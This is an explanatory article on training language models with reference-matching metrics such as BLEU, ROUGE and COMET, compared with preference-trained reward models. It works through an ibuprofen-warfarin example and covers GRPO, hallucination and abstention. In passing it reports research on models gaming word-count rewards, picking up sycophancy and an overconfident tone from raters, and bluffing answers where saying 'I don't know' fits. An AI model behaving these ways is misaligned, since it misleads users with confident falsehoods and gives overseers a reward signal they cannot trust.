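# Reference-matching metrics as a training signal for aligned behavior

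## How is a model trained to match a reference answer?

A reference-matching metric scores a text by comparing it with one that people already accept as good. Researchers built the two best-known metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, in the early 2000s to grade machine translations and automatic summaries, because grading by hand took too long. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) estimates that even a simple manual evaluation at one large summarization contest would take more than 3,000 hours. A program can compute a metric in seconds, and anyone who runs it on the same texts with the same settings gets the same score.

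The same functions can also help to train a language model. After pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word of text from the web, it makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that is asked about the capital of France and responds with more questions about capitals. Post-training teaches the model to behave as people want, which is roughly what the field means by aligned behavior. This requires a signal that separates good answers from bad ones. One such signal is how closely an answer resembles one already known to be good. Another comes from people picking the better of two answers.

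A reference is an answer to a prompt, written by a person or a strong model, that the developer treats as a good example. The policy is the model in training. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. In Lambert's account of language models, the situation is the prompt and the action is the entire answer, so a complete episode is one prompt and one answer. The reward is a single number for that answer. A function that computes the reward by comparing the answer with a reference is a reference-based metric.

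### Raising the probability of the reference

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen, a painkiller, with warfarin, a blood thinner. The combination raises the risk of bleeding, so the reference answer is "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin".

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most direct way to use it. The model does not generate an answer at all. The training program feeds it the prompt and the reference, and adjusts the model's weights so that the reference becomes more probable. At each position a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and SFT minimizes the negative of that sum:

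$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^*$ is the reference with its $T$ tokens, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. If the reference has "not" after "do" and the model gives "not" a probability of 0.5, that position adds $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ to the loss. At a probability of 0.05, it would add about 3.0. Training therefore pulls the model toward the reference most strongly where the model gave the reference's next token a low probability.

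This is the pretraining loss applied to different data. The main change is masking the prompt, so the model learns to produce answers but not to predict users' questions. Developers also use smaller batches than in pretraining, and a learning rate that Lambert puts at one to two orders of magnitude lower. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) refers to this procedure when it describes standard practice as maximizing the log probability of human demonstrations.

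SFT uses no metric because the model generates no text to compare with the reference. In the other route, the model generates an answer, a metric scores it against the reference, and that score becomes the reward. What the model learns therefore depends on how the metric computes the score.

### Counting shared words

An overlap metric counts the n-grams, or sequences of $n$ consecutive words, that two texts have in common. A unigram is one word and a bigram is two. Precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

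BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced for machine translation in 2002, rests on precision. For each length $n$ it computes

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g),\ \max_{r} \text{count}_{r}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g)}$$

where $g$ runs over the distinct n-grams of the candidate and $r$ over the references. The minimum in the numerator is the clipping. An n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in whichever single reference contains it most often. Take the candidate "warfarin warfarin warfarin": all three of its words occur in the reference, so plain precision would be 3/3, while clipped precision is 1/3. Without the clip, as Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, explains, a translation system could inflate its score by repeating phrases that are likely to match.

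Precision alone would favor very short candidates, since a single correct word scores 100%. BLEU therefore multiplies by a brevity penalty BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

In the penalty, $c$ is the length of the candidate and $r$ is the length of the reference closest to it in length. The exponential of averaged logarithms is a geometric mean, so a zero at any of the four n-gram lengths makes the whole score zero. This rarely matters in translation research, where BLEU is normally computed from counts added up over a test set of thousands of sentences, but it matters a great deal when grading a single answer. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses BLEU as a reward and applies smoothing, a small correction that keeps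 the score above zero when none of the longer n-grams match.

ROUGE turns the ratio around, because a summary should cover what the reference covers. ROUGE-N is n-gram recall:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{number of matching n-grams}}{\text{number of n-grams in the reference}}$$

When there are several references, Lin computes the score against each one separately and keeps the maximum. But BLEU pools the references, so a candidate can match one n-gram in one reference and the next in another.

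Lin also defined ROUGE-L, which uses the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its length divided by the length of the reference gives recall, and divided by the length of the candidate gives precision. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share exactly one bigram with it ("the gunman"), so ROUGE-2 scores them alike. ROUGE-L gives the first candidate 0.75 and the second 0.5, because the first has three words in the same order as the reference and the second has only two. Many later users report F1 versions of all these scores and call them ROUGE.

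Suppose the policy produces two answers to the question about warfarin. Candidate A is "do take ibuprofen with warfarin". Candidate B is "avoid combining warfarin and ibuprofen".

All five words of A occur in the six-word reference, so its unigram precision is 5/5, its recall is 5/6, and its F1 is 10/11, or 0.91. Three of A's four bigrams occur in the reference (all but "do take"), as do two of its three trigrams and one of its two four-word sequences. The geometric mean of 1, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2 is 0.71. A is one word shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$. BLEU is the product of these two numbers, 0.58.

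B shares only the two drug names with the reference. Its precision is 2/5, its recall 2/6 and its F1 4/11, or 0.36. None of its bigrams match, so without smoothing its BLEU is 0.

The dangerous answer, A, scores best on every measure, and the scores are correctly calculated. A differs from the reference by one word out of six, and an overlap metric gives that word the same weight as "with".

Adding a second reference, "avoid combining ibuprofen and warfarin", changes the result for only some metrics. B contains exactly the same words as this reference, so its best unigram F1 rises to 1.0 and it beats A. B still loses under unsmoothed BLEU. It has the drug names in the opposite order, so it matches one bigram and no trigrams, and its score stays at 0. A's score rises to 0.71 because the new reference is the same length as A, which removes the brevity penalty.

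### Comparing meaning instead of spelling

Later metrics replace the word count with a neural network. BERTScore runs the candidate and the reference through a pretrained language model such as BERT, which turns each token into a vector that depends on the words around it. It then matches each token to the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities to compute precision, recall and F1. "Avoid" can therefore get partial credit against "do not take", although they have no words in common. BERTScore is not trained on human judgments.

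COMET does. It is a learned metric, meaning a network that predicts a quality score. It encodes the source sentence $s$, the candidate translation $h$ and the reference $r$ as vectors, and a small network $f$ maps the three to a number:

$$\text{COMET}(s, h, r) = f(\text{enc}(s), \text{enc}(h), \text{enc}(r))$$

Its developers trained it on translations that people had graded, some on a continuous scale and some by marking and weighting individual errors. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted score and the human one, as Stap explains. BLEURT, another learned metric, also predicts human ratings but takes only the candidate and the reference as input, according to *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

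### From a score to a change in the weights

A score on its own trains nothing. The aim is a policy whose answers score well on average, so the quantity to maximize is the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(y, y^*)\big]$$

The difficulty is that gradient-based training needs to know how $J$ changes when a weight changes, and one cannot differentiate a count of matching words. The way around this is to notice that a change in the weights leaves the score of any given answer alone and alters only how probable the answer is. With the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient becomes

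$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y, y^*)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y, y^*)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The training program can estimate the right-hand side by sampling a few answers. For each answer, it computes the direction that would make the answer more probable and multiplies it by the answer's score. This method is called the policy gradient, and it works with any function $R$. Subtracting a baseline from $R$, such as the average score, leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy.

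SFT uses the same $\nabla \log \pi$, evaluated at the reference instead of at the model's own answers. The two are closer than they look. If the reward were 1 for an exact copy of the reference and 0 for everything else, the policy gradient would equal the SFT gradient multiplied by $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, the probability of producing the reference word for word. For a long answer that factor is nearly zero, and training would stand still. A metric that gives partial credit supplies a usable signal much earlier. (Some recent methods do without a text comparison and make the model's probability of the reference the reward itself.)

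Minimum risk training is an older form of the same idea, from machine translation. It replaces the reward with a discrepancy $\Delta$ between answer and reference, such as 1 minus the metric, and minimizes the expected discrepancy over the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x, y^*) \in \mathcal{D}} \ \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}(x)} P(y \mid x; \theta)\, \Delta(y, y^*)$$

The set $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ should contain every possible translation, but nobody can list them all, so training uses a short list of candidates instead. Yan and colleagues first train a model on references in the ordinary way, then take 12 candidates per sentence from beam search, a procedure that keeps the most probable partial outputs at each step. If the list holds only the two ibuprofen answers, at equal probability, and $\Delta$ is 1 minus the unigram F1, the risk is $0.5 \times 0.09 + 0.5 \times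 0.64 \approx 0.36$. If the model raises A's probability to 0.9, the risk falls to 0.15, so minimizing risk makes the model more likely to recommend the combination.

Best-of-$N$ selection is simpler. The model generates $N$ answers, the metric scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the model's weights, so to train the model, developers run SFT on the answers they kept, a method usually called rejection sampling. A reference-based metric can only score answers to prompts that have a reference. A user's new question has none, so in practice the metric is used to select training data and can't choose among answers in a live conversation.

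Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm that most often turns up in recent work with metric rewards. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect, as a baseline. GRPO drops that network and compares answers with one another. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer receives an advantage:

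$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. For example, in a group of four answers with unigram F1 as the reward, the mean reward is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.35.

| Answer | Safe advice? | Unigram F1 | Advantage |
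|---|---|---|---|
| do take ibuprofen with warfarin | no | 0.91 | +1.17 |
| never take ibuprofen with warfarin | yes | 0.73 | +0.65 |
| avoid combining warfarin and ibuprofen | yes | 0.36 | −0.39 |
| taking both is fine | no | 0.00 | −1.43 |

The update pushes hardest toward the first answer and away from a correct one. Only the ranking and spacing within the group matter. If all four had scored 0.9, every deviation from the mean would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. Because the deviations are divided by the standard deviation, a group of two answers that score 0.50 and 0.51 yields advantages of −1 and +1, just as a group scoring 0 and 1 would. Lambert notes that this gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards barely vary, and that some variants of GRPO leave the division out for that reason.

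The full objective limits the size of each step:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ measures how much more probable answer $y_i$ has become since the old policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generated it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an answer with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has grown by 20%. (Implementations usually compute the ratio token by token.)

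The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_0(y \mid x))$ over the policy's own answers, where $\pi_0$ is the model as it stood before this stage of training, usually the result of SFT. The literature tends to write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and call it the reference model, an unlucky name that has nothing to do with reference answers. GRPO normally puts the penalty in the objective, as above. Stiennon and colleagues, who train with PPO, subtract it from the reward of each answer:

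$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

If training has made candidate A ten times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty reduces the reward from 0.91 to 0.68. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it began. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps the answers similar to those on which their reward network was trained. Word counts are not trained, but a policy can game them too, and the penalty lowers the reward for odd text that scores highly. Many recent setups that train models to reason switch the penalty off, according to Lambert.

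### Learning the reward from preferences

The alternative to a reference is a preference judgment, in which a person or a model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The training methods above need a number for each answer rather than a comparison, so developers use a reward model to produce one. They usually build it by adding a small layer to a language model, often one that has already been through SFT. The layer outputs a single score $r_\phi(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$.

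The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength and wins a comparison in proportion to it. If the strength is $e^{r}$, the probability that people choose answer $y_c$ over answer $y_r$ depends only on the difference in score:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x, y_c)}}{e^{r_\phi(x, y_c)} + e^{r_\phi(x, y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

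Training makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, which means minimizing the pairwise loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all the comparisons. Say a pharmacist compares the two ibuprofen answers and picks B, while the untrained network gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The model then puts the probability of the pharmacist's choice at $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$, for a loss of 1.31. Reversing the scores would bring the loss down to 0.31, and the gradient moves them in that direction. B does not need to resemble any particular wording.

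Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Stiennon and colleagues choose the constant so that the human-written reference summaries in their data average 0. A positive score then means that the network scored a summary higher than the average reference.

A trained reward model needs only the prompt and the answer, so it can also score answers to questions that have no reference. The method for updating the weights from the score can stay the same. Chang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward this way, using GRPO in both runs. One run used BLEU against the reference as the reward, and the other used the output of an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

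## What does a reference teach that a preference judgment does not, and what does it leave out?

A BLEU score compares an output with a text that somebody wrote for that particular prompt, while a reward model's score is based on thousands of choices between answers to other prompts.

### What each signal contains

A pharmacist who writes the reference on taking ibuprofen with warfarin adds a fact to training that the model may lack. A rater without medical training can't supply that fact, and has to look it up or guess when choosing between two fluent answers that disagree on whether the drugs can be combined. A reference is also much more detailed than a preference judgment. SFT gets a target for every token of a 50-token reference, while a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, however long the answers are.

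References help most at the start, when a model may still respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions, as in Lambert's example. A rater comparing two such responses can only prefer one list of questions to the other, and that preference doesn't show what an answer would look like. SFT on "Paris" immediately raises the probability of a real answer. This is why preference training usually starts from a model that has already had SFT, as it did for Stiennon and colleagues.

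A reference doesn't show which departures from it are serious. Stiennon and colleagues point out that maximizing likelihood makes no distinction between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. Suppose the reference begins with "avoid" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.05. The loss at that position is 3.0 whether the remaining probability is on "skip", which has a similar meaning, or on "combine", which doesn't. Careless references also count as much as careful ones, so the model has an incentive to reproduce both.

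Nor does SFT comment on the model's own mistakes. In training, the model always continues text that the reference's writer began. In use, it continues its own text, slips included, and no reference shows how to go on from there. A developer might try to manufacture the missing comment by pairing each reference with an answer from the model and declaring the reference the winner. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, analyzed a simple (linear) version of this idea and proved that, on average, it changes the weights exactly as SFT does. The part of the update that comes from the model's own answers is

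$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1. Pushing down everything the model produces, good and bad alike, cancels out. In this setting the model's own answers become informative only once somebody has judged them individually.

In a preference judgment, the rater compares answers that the model actually gave and can reject one for a single missing "not". The rater can also pick an answer that is better than anything a reference writer would have produced. A reference-based metric cannot reward that improvement, because an exact copy of the reference already gets the maximum score and an overlap metric lowers the score for every change.

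### Is the reference a ceiling?

Some researchers conclude from this last point that imitation can't take a model past the quality of its references. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) make this argument for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. To check how good the references were, they took 2,009 sentences per language pair from FLORES-200, a collection of professional translations, and compared the references with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA, an open 13-billion-parameter model. They scored both with two learned metrics that need only the source sentence and the translation. The scores below are from one of these metrics, KIWI-XXL, averaged over five languages, with the share of sentences on which the model scored above the reference.

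| Translation | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 85.3 | 87.9 |
| ALMA | 88.3 (73% above) | 85.6 (42% above) |
| GPT-4 | 89.2 (79% above) | 87.3 (49% above) |

The other metric, XCOMET, puts the shares lower, at 54–60% into English and 35–38% from English.

The column for translation into English is weaker evidence than it looks. FLORES-200 consists of English sentences that translators rendered into other languages, so in this direction the reference is the original and the source is a translation. Xu and colleagues give the English sentence "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" as an example of a flawed reference. The CEP is Haiti's electoral council and Martelly was Haiti's president, so the sentence is about the fifth council of his presidency. The Chinese version says instead that he was selected for the council five times, and both models faithfully translated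 that mistake. A metric that compares the English only with the Chinese will penalize the accurate English reference.

Translation from English is the fairer test because people wrote those references as translations. On average, the references scored slightly higher than the models' output, but a model scored higher on a third to a half of the sentences. Some gold translations are therefore probably worse than what a model can already produce, although these scores come from a metric and not a person. Human raters don't always rank references first either. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers score references alongside the output of four models. The references came third of five when raters used their own criteria, and narrowly last when they had first gone through a list of possible errors.

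ALMA is a counterexample to the strict form of the claim, because its developers had fine-tuned it on human references. On test sets from WMT, the annual translation competition, it scored 81.5 when translating into English, against 80.1 for the references, but 82.7 against 83.5 when translating from English. A model can exceed its references, for instance because it draws on pretraining and doesn't repeat every writer's individual slips, but nothing in the SFT loss rewards it for doing so.

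Xu and colleagues then tried to supply the push. For each source sentence they had three translations (the reference, GPT-4's and ALMA's). They took the one with the highest average metric score as the chosen answer $y_c$ and the one with the lowest as the rejected answer $y_r$. Their starting point was direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both against the starting model. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) drops the comparison with the starting model and adds the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer:

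$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

These are the average KIWI-XXL scores on the WMT test sets:

| Training | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA, no further training | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| DPO on the pairs | 81.4 | 82.1 |
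| CPO on the pairs | 82.4 | 85.7 |

Replacing the references with better ones hardly helped, as one would expect if the model had nothing left to learn from imitation. But DPO, trained on the same pairs, made ALMA slightly worse. The gain needed both the preference term and the imitation (SFT) term, and Xu and colleagues report that adding the SFT term to DPO also improves DPO considerably. It's hard to conclude from this result that preferences are a better signal than references, because half of the winning loss is imitation.

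The model also learned more from rejected translations that were natural near-misses than from artificially corrupted ones. When Xu and colleagues replaced the rejected translations with copies of the chosen ones that had words randomly deleted and swapped, the score for translation from English fell from 85.7 to 83.1. KIWI-XXL both helped pick the training pairs and graded the result, which could bias the scores. As a check, four bilingual raters scored English translations of 400 Chinese sentences from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 to 5.16. Summarization offers a clearer case, since raters preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' largest preference-trained model to the references about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length.

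### Why learning to judge first can beat learning to write

The success of reward models is surprising, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling new answers from the policy adds no new human judgments. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions, and the optimization is exact, then training a reward model and optimizing a policy against it leads to the same policy as fitting the policy to the comparisons directly.

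Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts in two ways, using the same human comparisons, starting model and optimizer (DPO). In the direct version, they ran DPO on the human comparisons. In the indirect version, they first trained a reward model on those comparisons. They then had the policy write 25 summaries of each post and ran DPO on pairs made of the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred the indirect version's summaries. When the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller and smaller subsets of the data, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points.

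Their explanation is that judging is often simpler than writing. In their maze analogy, a judge can learn what counts as success from a few examples of routes that reach the exit, each marked as better than routes that don't, while teaching someone to walk the maze would require showing them the right turn at every junction. If a simple rule is enough to recognize a good summary, a network can learn that rule from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn good writing. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the policies that are best under some simple rule, not among all policies.

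Several results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of $N$ summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, so judging summaries doesn't seem to need a large network. Letting the policy practice on nearly three times as many posts brought almost no improvement, which counts against the rival explanation that the gains came from more practice.

They also tested the explanation by removing the gap between judging and writing. The indirect route gained at most about one percentage point when the task was to write a two-word summary, and nothing when they used ROUGE-L against the human reference to decide which summary was better. To predict a ROUGE-L score, a reward model must have learned the text of the reference for each post, and a network that has learned the text could output it directly.

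The ROUGE-L result illustrates a general problem with references. A reward model can't learn a simple principle from "resembles this text", because that rule is different for every prompt. "Covers the main point and invents nothing" is a single rule that applies to every post, including posts without a reference. However, these experiments all compare two ways of using preference data, and none compares preferences with SFT on references. Swamy and colleagues extend the explanation to SFT by argument and by citing other work, so it's a plausible reason for imitation to fall behind, but they haven't measured it.

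### What raters overlook

The simple rule people judge by may not be the one a developer wants. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to rate 900 answers (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions) from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked the same answers for ten kinds of error, and a regression estimated how much each kind lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating the most. Stating something false or misrepresenting the material in the prompt lowered it much less.

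Raters also miss many of the errors they are looking for. In a follow-up experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, and the researchers did the same more carefully on a smaller sample. The figures are the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

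| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The researchers acknowledge that they aren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis, but the gap is very large. The models date from 2023, but the people reading their answers have probably changed less since then than models have.

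Perceived assertiveness and overall quality were strongly correlated, at 0.68. That could mean raters reward confidence, or that good answers sound confident. Either way, a model that learns from such ratings will pick up the confident tone. Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. This comparison is weak evidence because the two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call it preliminary.

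Length has a similar effect. Raters in the same study preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Length also explained about a third of the advantage that Stiennon and colleagues' largest preference-trained model had over SFT. Hosking and colleagues cite Sharma and others' finding that optimizing for preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. They also cite a comparison of ChatGPT with human answers to programming questions, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answer 39% of the time, although 52% of its answers contained errors.

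Raters also disagree with each other. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) looked at the comparisons that Stiennon's team had collected. Raters agreed 72% of the time overall, where chance would give 50%. The 22 votes on one pair of summaries about a road trip split 11 to 11, while all 22 votes on another pair went to the same summary.

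Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on different selections of 2,000 comparisons each. The model trained on a mixture of clear and contested pairs was the best at predicting new preferences, but its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with expert ratings of factual consistency, compared with 0.53 for ROUGE-1, which just counts shared words. A model trained only on the clearest pairs reached 0.75 on consistency but did worse on relevance, with 0.51 against 0.74. A reward model can therefore predict people's choices well but track factual consistency poorly, and the selection of training pairs affects the size of that gap.

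A persuasive tone in the model's answer cannot change the reference, because the reference text is fixed before the model answers. This does not establish that training on references makes the model more honest.

### Imitating someone who knows more

Suppose the training data pair the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the reference "Hubbard County". Before training on this example, the model guesses Louisiana, New Mexico or Texas. SFT raises the probability of "Hubbard County", which may teach the model the fact. It also rewards the model for naming a specific place when it can't answer the question and lacks the grounds that the reference's writer had.

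This example comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, in which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this worry. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that weren't in the training data.

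The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Once it had learned them, it did worse on everything else. A linear regression described the effect well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has fitted, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the training set is unknown, a model that has fitted all of the known facts and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6%. If training continues until the model has fitted the unknown facts too, the predicted score drops to 36.4%.

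Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S only on facts it didn't know, then tested it on questions it had reliably answered before. Accuracy was 95.6% when they stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. A model trained for just as long on facts it already knew well stayed at 98.4%. The damage also reached types of question that weren't in the training data, so learning where obscure places are can make a model worse at saying who founded a company. This fits the idea that the model is learning to answer without grounds.

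Most of the harm came late in training, and stopping after 5 to 10 passes or removing the unknown facts largely avoided it. The experiment used only one model and one-line answers, but later work supports the general finding. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, a 2025 paper that reviews this research, describes two such results. Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions in the style of the training answers to unfamiliar questions. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that newly learned names became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman and colleagues report that Llama 3's developers took care to align their fine-tuning examples with what the model already knew from pretraining.

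Imitation can produce falsehoods even if all the training text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for models that learn to match the distribution of a body of text, as in pretraining. For example, no pattern links a person to a birthday, so the model can only memorize birthdays one by one. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because it has learned that a date belongs there without learning which date. SFT uses the same loss on far less data.

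If models imitate the kind of answer that goes with unfamiliar questions, then changing that answer should help. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on a training set in which half the answers were unknown to the model, replacing each unknown answer with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. With longer training, that model's accuracy fell to 38.8%, while the first model's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%.

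References can teach a model to abstain, but the right places for "I don't know" depend on which questions that model can answer, and the person writing the reference can't see that. Gekhman and colleagues needed 170 attempts by the model at each question to find out, and a different model would need different labels.

### The price of "I don't know"

How a reward treats abstention comes down to simple arithmetic. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best guess is correct. If a match with the reference scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore never does worse, even on a birthday, where a blind guess has a chance of 1 in 365. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $c$ points while "I don't know" still scores 0. Guessing earns

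$$p \cdot 1 - (1 - p)\,c$$

which is positive only if $p > c/(1+c)$. With $c = 1$ the model should abstain whenever its confidence is below 0.5, with $c = 3$ below 0.75 and with $c = 9$ below 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but their own formula gives 3.)

Applied to the two models above, the same arithmetic gives these totals per 100 questions:

| Penalty for an error | Always answers | May say "I don't know" |
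|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| 1 | −14.0 | 13.9 |
| 3 | −128.0 | −31.0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model that bluffs scores higher, because it gets a few more questions right and its 57 errors, against about 22 for the other model, don't lower its score. Any penalty above roughly 0.2 per error reverses the order. With a penalty of 3, both models would have scored higher by answering nothing, because even the cautious one is right only 62% of the time when it answers.

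Most tests use the top row. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating the penalty in the test questions so that a model can adjust to it. Models also have some threshold of their own. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B could abstain but was given no threshold, and it tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. By the formula above, a model should act this way if an error loses about 0.63 points.

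During training the effect is easy to follow through GRPO. Say the policy answers a question four times, with one correct answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know". These are the resulting advantages:

| Answer | Match scores 1, all else 0 | Errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| correct | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| wrong | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| wrong | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.30 |

Plain matching gives an honest "I don't know" the same score as a false answer, so the update discourages both equally. If the model gets the question wrong every time, all the scores are equal and the update doesn't move it from guessing to abstaining. A small penalty for false answers makes abstaining score higher than answering wrongly, without any change to the references.

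Overlap metrics make the problem worse because they give partial credit to wrong answers. If the reference is "her birthday is 10 December", the guess "her birthday is 3 June" gets a unigram F1 of 0.6 because three of its five words match, while "I do not know" gets 0. This makes $c$ negative in the formula.

A refusal's score can also depend on accidents of wording. When the reference is "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin", the answer "I do not know" scores 0.40 because it shares the words "do" and "not". The correct advice "avoid combining warfarin and ibuprofen" scores only 0.36, and "Please ask a pharmacist" scores 0.

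Caveats lower the score for a similar reason. With sensible advice added, the full reference becomes "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin but ask your pharmacist". This contains all six words of the reference, but precision drops to 6/10 and F1 to 0.75. The dangerous answer that leaves out "not" scores 0.91. BLEU also ranks the dangerous answer higher, at 0.58 compared with 0.52. When the references contain no caveats, optimizing either score rewards a policy for omitting them. SFT also tends to discourage caveats, since each reference that begins with a direct answer lowers the combined probability of all other openings, including "I'm not sure".

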